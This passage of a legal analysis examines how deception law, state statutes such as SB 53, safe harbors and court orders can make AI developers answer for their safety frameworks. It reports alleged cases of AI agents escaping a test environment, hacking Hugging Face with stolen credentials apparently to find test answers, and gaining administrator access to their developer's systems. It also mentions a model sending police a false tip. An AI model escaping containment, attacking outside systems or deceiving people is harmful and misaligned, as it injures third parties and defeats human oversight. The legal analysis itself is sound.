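|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Almost certainly not, because no evidence could disprove it. |
| "Our models have robust safeguards." | Perhaps. "Robust" is a matter of opinion, but the sentence implies that there are safeguards. |
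| "We intend to hire outside testers for our most capable models." | Only if Larkfield had no such intention when it published the sentence, or had since dropped the plan without telling anyone. |
| "Outside experts test every model before release." | Yes, as soon as Larkfield released a model without the test. |

A state would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken its rule that a High-capability system must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, unless OpenAI had released a model with no safeguards or its own staff had concluded that the safeguards fell short. OpenAI's promise to announce any loosening of its requirements in response to a competitor is much easier to check, because a state can see whether OpenAI made the announcement.

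A promise that was sincere when made can become misleading if the company stops keeping it but leaves it on its website, because readers will take it as a description of current practice. The FTC has brought cases over privacy policies on roughly this basis since the late 1990s. A developer that openly replaces its framework, as Anthropic has done several times, is therefore in a better position than one that leaves the old text up and ignores it.

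### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face believes the AI was looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The company found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

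In early August, fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and halt some of its riskier cybersecurity tests. They also warned that it might have broken consumer law, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. In the letter, published as the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), they objected that OpenAI had never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" environment was in fact secure or isolated. Alabama later opened an investigation under its own consumer protection law.

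### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a coordinated attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua reports that the state put the number at about 700. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

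No court has yet tested the state's allegations. The deception claim depends on the difference between the two columns below, both of which give the state's version of events:

| What OpenAI told the public | What happened |
|---|---|
| It ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. | For weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. |
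| Its test environments were strong enough to keep models from breaking out. | Agents reached the public internet and attacked other organizations, and some gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems. |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development. | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training models and experimenting with them. |
| It had lost control of agents in 27 incidents. | It told state investigators of more than 80. |

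The figure of 27 comes from Xinhua's account of the complaint. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and then obstructed the investigation. According to the state, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted account, reports that the state alleges OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. Other press accounts of the suit do not mention this allegation. If the state pursues it, the case could become the most direct test so far of whether a government can enforce a frontier safety framework as a public promise.

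Bonta is asking the judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, return money it obtained improperly, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalties for both defendants would total $400,000 if the judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, or $5 billion if the judge counted one for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading assurance.

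OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes a fuller statement in which OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organizations affected, and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI took these steps after the attack, but the deception claim depends mainly on what it told the public beforehand.

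### How strong is the deception claim?

The state's best evidence is probably OpenAI's assurance that its test environments could contain its models, because this is a statement of fact and the models got out. Intent does not matter under the UCL, but OpenAI can still argue that no reasonable reader takes a description of a security measure as a guarantee that it will never fail. The alleged warning signs matter because if OpenAI kept assuring the public of constant oversight while its agents were already loose on the internet, the assurance was false when OpenAI made it, not just too optimistic.

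The claim about 27 incidents is harder to judge. A partial disclosure can deceive people who reasonably take it to be complete. The state would have to show that readers took OpenAI's figure that way, and OpenAI may reply that it counted differently or found the other incidents later.

OpenAI can also question whether customers cared about its safety promises. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a vacation may never have thought about how OpenAI tests unreleased models. But businesses that connect OpenAI's agents to their own systems have an obvious interest in whether OpenAI can control those agents.

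Even if the state fully won its deception claim, the effect on safety would be limited, because a company can obey an order not to mislead the public by withdrawing its promise. This may be why the state added a claim of **public nuisance**, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. That claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised. California Attorney General Bonta argued in the press release announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A judge who agreed could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

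OpenAI also made promises to the state. When Bonta cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. OpenAI cannot rewrite that agreement at will, as it can a published framework. It is unclear whether the suit relies on the agreement.

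### Does the suit rely on SB 53?

The complaint does not appear to include a claim under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Its caption cites only the UCL and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, and the state seeks the UCL's $2,500 penalty, not the much larger one available under SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly by arguing that a violation of it made OpenAI's conduct "unlawful" under the UCL, but press accounts do not report that it has.

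SB 53's incident-reporting rule would have been a poor fit. According to the broadcaster KQED, developers have to report an incident to the state only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The UCL has no such exclusion, and its breadth also attracts other plaintiffs. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Unlike Bonta, they will have to show that they lost money or property.

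### Eight states and the FTC

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits against OpenAI. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety while its products were harming people, especially children. The states allege, for example, that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence and gave dangerous medical advice.

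Their examples of misleading statements vary a good deal in strength:

- OpenAI allegedly described ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. This is close to puffery, although the states can argue that parents took it seriously.
- It rated its app as suitable for ages 12 and up, or 13 and up. This is more specific, and a parent might well rely on it.
- It allegedly broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The pledge is easy to check, but the states may find it hard to show that it affected anyone's decision to use ChatGPT.

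The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, a claim that doesn't depend on any safety statement. Iowa has added a count over the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

The FTC has not accused any AI company of deception over these events. On September 30 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but did not say what conduct it was examining (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents, Axios reported (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). A source told Axios that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios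 Reports*, 2026).

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies claimed with what happened. The FTC made a similar request in an earlier investigation of OpenAI, asking for the company's public statements about the accuracy, limitations and risks of its products, according to the law firm FKKS. That investigation does not seem to have led to a case.

| Action | Does it depend on safety statements? | Status in early December 2026 |
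|---|---|---|
| California's suit | The UCL claim does in large part, but the nuisance claim does not | Filed November 16 |
| Eight states' suits | Mostly, apart from the claims about children's data and Iowa's count on agents | Filed October 14 |
| FTC investigation | Unclear, though it covers marketing materials | Gathering documents |

### Statements to investors

Investors can sue over false safety claims too. The main federal rule against securities fraud requires them to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they lost money because of it.

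In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, and Massey's share price fell. The company had told investors that its accident rate was better than the industry's. Shareholders alleged the rate was false because Massey failed to report many injuries. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*, and Massey's new owner later settled for $265 million. An accident rate is far easier to disprove than a slogan about putting safety first. AI developers who publish test scores or incident counts are giving investors similar figures.

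Proving a loss can still be difficult. Investors who bought BP shares before the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in 2010 alleged that BP had exaggerated its safety procedures. In 2015 the Fifth Circuit refused to let them sue as a single class, partly because some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the real risk.

A company faces a stricter rule when it first sells shares to the public. It has to file a registration statement that describes the main risks to its business, and buyers can sue over an important error in the statement without proving that the company knew about it. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. A developer that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" without having tested them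 would risk being sued.

Warning investors about a danger protects a company only if the warning is up to date. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for reporting that its risks had not materially changed when, the investors alleged, it already knew that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data. Anthropic would face the same problem if it described harmful actions by its models as a mere possibility in a registration statement. The nonprofits' complaint cites a news report that one of Anthropic's models had already sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police.

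A company is therefore under pressure to be frank in its registration documents about dangers that its marketing may play down, and a state attorney general can compare the two.

### Does this reward silence?

Deception law applies only to companies that make claims, so the easiest way to avoid it is to claim nothing. After the California decision, for example, Nike withheld its next report on labor conditions from the public and did not resume public reporting until 2005. The dissenting justices in *Kasky* objected that Nike's critics could speak freely while Nike had to defend every factual error in court. An AI developer could make the same complaint about its critics.

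The objection is weaker against specific, modest statements. A company that writes "we tested this model for two weeks and found these problems" faces little legal risk if the statement is true. Developers are unlikely to stop talking about safety altogether, because business customers ask about it before they buy. But the law does push companies to replace firm promises with vague ones, which are less useful to everyone, including later plaintiffs in negligence cases.

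California's SB 53 limits the ability of the largest AI developers to stay silent about safety. It requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits materially false statements about whether they have done so. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI says it complied.

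Developers still don't have to disclose many incidents that occur during testing, according to KQED's account of the reporting rules. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself asked California lawmakers to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026).

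## How do statutes attach liability to safety frameworks?

In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California has to persuade a judge that OpenAI misled the public or endangered it. A legislature can simplify such cases by writing safety frameworks into statute, and American states have tried this in several ways. California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Ohio and Texas offer a legal defense to companies that follow a recognized framework. Colorado passed a law requiring companies to follow one, then repealed it before it took effect.

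### Frameworks that a company must write and obey

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, and security for unreleased models. Another of the ten is how the company incorporates national and international standards, which can include the AI RMF, though the law doesn't require anyone to follow it.

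The statute sets almost no minimum for what a developer must promise. A developer that promised one short test of each model, and ran it, could comply. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, has described the duty as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes and explains any material change within 30 days.

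A company that fails to follow its framework can owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The same penalty applies to materially misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. That exception doesn't cover failing to follow the framework itself, so a company that sincerely misread its own rules could still owe a penalty, though perhaps a smaller one.

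New York and Illinois copied most of this design. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow the framework begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
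| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Clause on private lawsuits | None | The act creates no private right to sue | The act creates no private right to sue |

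New York's original penalties were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state reduced them to bring its law closer to California's.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) describes California's approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check them. Checking is harder because outsiders can seldom see whether a company ran a test it promised. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees who work on safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general.

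Illinois went further and became the first state to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor will see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the act's requirements, including the company's duty to follow its framework. The company must then publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the attorney general. An injured person's lawyer could read the published report, so the audits may produce evidence for private negligence suits.

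SB 53 could also make federal guidance binding on a developer that chooses to follow it, even if the guidance isn't binding under federal law. The state's emergency services office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting incidents are at least as strict as California's. A developer may choose to follow that document instead, but then failing to meet its standards violates SB 53. Illinois extends this option to its whole act, if the federal document also requires outside audits.

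### Frameworks as a defense

Ohio's Data Protection Act, passed in 2018, gives businesses sued in tort after a data breach an affirmative defense if they had a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to a framework listed in the statute. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-171. The program must also suit the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data.

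Suppose hackers steal patient records from an Ohio clinic that follows the Cybersecurity Framework, and the patients sue for negligence. In an ordinary suit, a jury could still find the clinic careless. Under the statute, the clinic wins if it proves that it conformed to the framework. But the framework is so open-ended that arguing over whether the clinic "reasonably" conformed would probably be much the same as arguing over whether it was careless.

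The Ohio legislature also wrote that the act does not set a minimum standard, so the patients can't use the act itself to argue that a clinic without a listed framework was careless. Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2021, but Connecticut's protects a business only from punitive damages.

Texas wrote NIST's AI guidance into its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect in January 2026. The act prohibits a short list of practices, such as intentionally building an AI system to encourage people to harm themselves. The attorney general enforces it and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation the company cannot fix.

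TRAIGA gives a defense to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. This is narrower than Fryc's summary, which describes a defense for companies that comply with the AI RMF. The defense also applies only when the state sues under TRAIGA, so an injured Texan who sues for negligence would still argue about NIST's guidance as evidence of reasonable care. Few companies are likely to need the defense because most of the prohibitions require intent, and a company is unlikely to learn from an internal review that it intentionally built, for example, a chatbot to encourage suicide.

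Other states have considered much broader protection. Fryc found bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont in early 2026 that would shield developers from product liability suits if they tested their systems according to industry best practices and filed a data sheet with the attorney general. Such a law would affect injured people far more than TRAIGA does.

### Do safe harbors work?

The best evidence on protecting people from liability when they follow safety guidelines comes from medicine. In 2014 Allen Kachalia and colleagues published a study of 266 malpractice claims filed in Oregon between 2002 and 2009. They found that if following a clinical guideline had protected doctors from liability, the result would have changed in the doctor's favor in only about 1 percent of the claims, or roughly three.

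A safe harbor helps only defendants who followed the guideline and would otherwise have had to pay, and few defendants meet both conditions. Maine tried one in the 1990s, letting doctors in several specialties use guidelines as a defense, and doctors apparently invoked it in only one lawsuit.

Kachalia's team thought the larger benefit might be to patient safety, if the promise of legal protection persuaded more doctors to follow guidelines. They could not test this because they were reviewing care that doctors had already given. No comparable study of Ohio's law seems to exist, and courts have rarely had to decide whether a business qualified for the law's defense.

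The Oregon result suggests that a safe harbor for AI developers would save them little money and deprive few injured people of compensation, but that depends on how demanding the framework is. Doctors lose the protection if they depart from a specific guideline, while a developer can do very little testing and still claim to have followed the AI RMF. A generous safe harbor for a vague framework could protect the kind of industry-wide neglect that courts can condemn under *The T.J. Hooper*.

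### What happened to Colorado's requirement

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI systems that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It required businesses using these systems to run a risk management program in line with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework. The act also offered a defense to companies that followed a framework and fixed their own violations. It came closer than any other state law to making NIST's AI RMF compulsory for private businesses in general.

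The law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, about six weeks before it was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A federal lawsuit had already challenged the original act, and the state's attorney general had said he would not enforce it that summer, Lowenstein Sandler reported. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws.

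The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending suit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it. The law focuses on telling people when automated tools materially influence decisions about them, and on their rights afterward. It drops the original duty to assess a system's impact in advance. It also appears to contain no references to NIST or ISO, since the working group that proposed the revision had removed those references.

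The replacement may still expose businesses to liability because, according to Holland & Knight (2026), it voids contract clauses that would make one company cover liability for another's discriminatory use of automated tools. An employer could not use such a clause to make its software vendor pay for the employer's own discrimination.

Montana has kept a much smaller requirement. Businesses that use AI to control critical infrastructure must have a risk management policy that considers outside standards. A power company could comply by explaining why it departed from NIST's advice.

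### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its own framework under SB 53 began in February 2026 and centered on an unclear sentence in that framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

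OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In its view, the safeguards were necessary only if a model with High cyber capability could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that this model could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that ability. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

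Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule, so the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the Midas Project's reading was correct.

In May, OpenAI published a compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it named as its framework under SB 53. The document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for most of these risks.

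The Midas Project complained again in September, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had not assigned a tier in any of the four categories to its major releases after May, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, or to the earlier preview of GPT-5.6, and had evaluated them under the Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, and repeated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

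The legal document is less firm than the complaint suggests. OpenAI wrote that it uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It set out no tiers for harmful manipulation, which also falls largely outside SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, certain crimes and cyberattacks committed without human oversight, and models that escape control.

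For cyberattacks, the missing tier may be absent in little more than name. OpenAI had already rated Astra as Critical, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes that level in terms that closely match tier 3.

Loss of control is the strongest part of the complaint. OpenAI wrote without qualification in the legal framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk. SB 53 separately requires a developer, when it releases a model, to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments under the framework and their results. If OpenAI made this estimate for Astra, it had to publish a summary, and if it made no estimate, it departed from its own framework.

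OpenAI could answer that it made the assessment under another name. Its Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement, which counts as a form of loss of control under the legal framework, and the Astra system card from OpenAI (2026) includes alignment evaluations. A judge would have to decide whether those tests amount to the promised estimate, and that decision would depend heavily on the wording OpenAI chose.

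No public enforcement action has followed. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reported at the end of September that the state was monitoring AI companies' compliance with California law generally. If a judge found one violation in each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, or 0.6 percent of the minimum annual revenue at which the duty applies to a developer.

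### What a company gains from two frameworks

A developer with a single framework could be penalized for breaking any promise in it, which would give it a reason to remove the ambitious ones. By writing a separate legal document, OpenAI can keep stricter rules in the Preparedness Framework without making each of them enforceable under SB 53. It can also revise those rules without publishing a justification within 30 days. In the legal framework, OpenAI gives another reason for separating the documents, which is that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the statute.

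The public gains something from this if the voluntary document is stricter. But the state can most easily enforce the document OpenAI uses less. When the Midas Project looked for results under the legal framework, it found evaluations under the voluntary one.

The attorney general could still argue that the duty to comply covers both documents. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI also wrote that the two documents together describe its practices. OpenAI would reply that the statute requires one framework and that it has clearly identified which one. No court seems to have ruled on this.

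Even if OpenAI is right, the Preparedness Framework would still have other legal effects. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. A jury could also consider the framework in a negligence case.

### Could breaking SB 53 prove negligence?

An injured person can't collect SB 53's penalty. But in an ordinary negligence suit, she might argue that the developer's violation of the statute should count as carelessness, the rule known as negligence per se. California's version is in section 669 of its Evidence Code, which creates a presumption of negligence if four conditions hold:

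- The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation of a public entity.
- The violation caused the death or injury.
- The injury resulted from the kind of event the law was designed to prevent.
- The injured person belonged to the group the law was designed to protect.

This is the stronger kind of presumption, which the defendant can rebut only by proving that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

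Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, is large enough for SB 53 to apply and promised outside testing in its published framework. It skips the test, and the criminal attacks the patient's hospital. The patient's lawyer would argue that although the framework is not a law, SB 53 requires Larkfield to follow it, so skipping the test violated a statute. SB 53 also preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law," and section 669 is existing law. The legislature restricted who could collect the penalty but did not forbid private suits.

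The clauses in the New York and Illinois statutes that deny a private right to sue would not clearly defeat this argument either. California appeals courts treat negligence per se as a way to prove an existing negligence claim, not as a separate right to sue, and the New York and Illinois statutes also preserve existing remedies. But a judge could read those clauses as a sign that the legislature did not want its standards used in private lawsuits.

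Larkfield's best answer is the third condition. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An injury to one patient is not the kind of disaster the law was designed to prevent. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a criminal directed at every step would probably not qualify.

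Larkfield could also argue that the legislature never meant to define reasonable care, since it declared that the act's purpose was "to create more transparency." *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) recounts that Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before signing this narrower one. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. Larkfield could add the objection from *Meyers* that companies have less reason to write strict rules if those rules set the legal standard.

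A duty to obey the framework goes beyond disclosure, which weakens the transparency argument. In the same declaration, the legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Still, Larkfield should win on negligence per se in the patient's case. The result could be different if the same skipped test had let a model attack dozens of hospitals on its own, killing more than 50 patients. The law was designed to prevent that kind of event, and the patients are an obvious group for it to protect. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the attack.

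California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) offers private plaintiffs another way to use SB 53. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base a UCL claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under it. A business that lost money because a developer violated its own framework could make a similar argument. The business could seek a court order and the return of money the developer had obtained from it, but not damages or SB 53's penalty.

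### Who may change a standard once it is law?

AI frameworks change often, so a legislature that names one in a statute must decide whether to include later versions. It can adopt only the version that exists when it votes. If it also adopts every future version, whoever writes the framework can change the law. When the writer is a private body, this raises a constitutional problem under the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits a legislature's ability to give lawmaking power to private bodies.

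The leading case on delegating lawmaking power to private parties is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for every mine. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it gave some businesses power over their competitors. State courts apply their own versions of this doctrine. In 1919 the Kansas Supreme Court rejected a statute that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, reasoning that lawmakers who wanted a rule from the code should copy it into a bill and pass it.

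A private body can still help if a public agency makes the final decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company calculates how much money the program needs, because the Federal Communications Commission has to approve the result. Massachusetts could safely adopt its chosen edition of the boiler code for the same reason.

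Ohio's law gives a business one year to conform after a listed framework changes, and some of those frameworks come from private bodies. Texas's law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. The constitutional risk is lower in both states because a company that ignores the new version loses a defense but doesn't break the law. NIST is also a public agency, although a state may have doubts about letting federal officials rewrite its law.

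California avoids most of the problem by making each company follow its own framework. The law in *Carter Coal* let some producers impose rules on others, while under SB 53 a developer's revision binds only that developer. But a developer can also lower its own standard. A legislature that wanted one standard for the whole industry would have to adopt a fixed edition and keep updating it, or give an agency that job.

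### Could Congress override these laws?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

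By June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had proposed a new bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. In the same week, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism," in which Congress would turn the main features of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national rule, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Neither proposal seems to have become law as of early December 2026.

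Preemption could block injured people's lawsuits even if Congress did not mention such suits. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a driver argued that Honda had been negligent in selling her car without an airbag. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that her claim conflicted with federal regulators' deliberate decision to let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. It ruled this way even though Congress had written that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law.

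If a federal statute let AI developers choose their own safety measures, a developer might make the same argument, that a jury may not punish it for a choice Congress had left open. Congress could prevent this by stating clearly that compliance is only evidence of reasonable care and that state courts may require more.

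## Can a judge order a company to follow a safety standard?

A judge can order a single company to follow a voluntary standard without any new law. For example, a judge ordered Domino's to make its website meet WCAG when no federal regulation required other pizza chains to do the same. In 2026, Florida and a group of nonprofits asked judges to issue similar orders against AI developers.

### Injunctions, consent decrees and settlements

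An **injunction** is a judge's order to do or stop doing something. A permanent injunction follows a ruling that the defendant broke the law. A temporary one, which federal courts call preliminary, prevents harm while the case continues. In a **consent decree**, the two sides agree on terms and the judge adopts them as a court order, usually without anyone admitting fault.

An ordinary settlement is only a contract. If Larkfield promised in a settlement with the injured patient to hire outside testers and then didn't, she would normally have to sue again for breach of contract. If the judge had written the promise into an order, she could ask the same judge to hold Larkfield in contempt. The judge could then fine Larkfield for each day it disobeyed. She would only have to show that Larkfield had not done what the order required, not that skipping the test was careless or had hurt anyone.

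The FTC can also issue orders itself, and a company that violates one can owe more than $50,000 per violation. Either kind of order covers only the company and the people who act for it, so Larkfield's competitors could go on skipping the test.

Judges already give AI companies detailed orders when the legal basis is clear. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in a copyright case told OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT outputs, and in June a second judge refused to reconsider the order (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025). In February 2026 another judge barred OpenAI from using the name "cameo" in its video generator while a trademark suit continued (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI could tell what each order required, and a violation would have been easy to prove.

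### An order too vague to enforce

LabMD tested patients' samples for cancer. In 2005 its billing manager installed file-sharing software that exposed the names, Social Security numbers and medical information of 9,300 people, according to the National Law Review's *Vague FTC Order Addressing Data Security Struck Down*. The FTC brought a case in 2013. An administrative judge dismissed it for lack of proof that consumers had suffered substantial injury, but the commissioners overruled him, according to Midpage's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*.

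The FTC's commissioners ordered LabMD to run a comprehensive security program "reasonably designed" to protect consumers' data. LabMD also had to hire an independent professional to assess the program every two years and notify the people whose records had leaked (Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD In Challenge To FTC Data Security Enforcement Action*).

In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. The judges assumed, without deciding, that the company's poor security had been an unfair practice. They objected that the order did not require LabMD to stop doing anything specific and held it to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2018).

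The court based its reasoning on what would happen at a contempt hearing, where the FTC would need clear and convincing evidence of a violation, a heavier burden than in an ordinary civil case. If the FTC complained that LabMD had not installed a certain safeguard, the FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable program needs it, and LabMD's expert would disagree. Since the order never mentioned the safeguard, the judge could not find that LabMD had disobeyed. The judge could add it to the order, but the same dispute would arise over the next safeguard, until the judge was in effect managing the company's security.

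The LabMD order failed even though it required an outside assessor. That requirement didn't help because the assessor would have had no standard more specific than "reasonable" to check the company's work against.

The LabMD decision binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. It has less effect on consent orders, because a company that agrees to terms normally gives up its right to appeal them. But a court can still refuse when the FTC asks it to enforce vague terms. Boshell argues in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* that the ruling casts doubt on existing FTC orders.

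### What a judge can enforce

The FTC's 2015 settlement with Wyndham avoided the problem by requiring yearly audits against a named standard, the payment card industry's. Independent auditors were to conduct them for 20 years. If an auditor certified that Wyndham met the standard, the FTC would generally treat the company as meeting the order's broader duty to run a reasonable security program. Both sides therefore knew in advance what would count as compliance with that vague duty.

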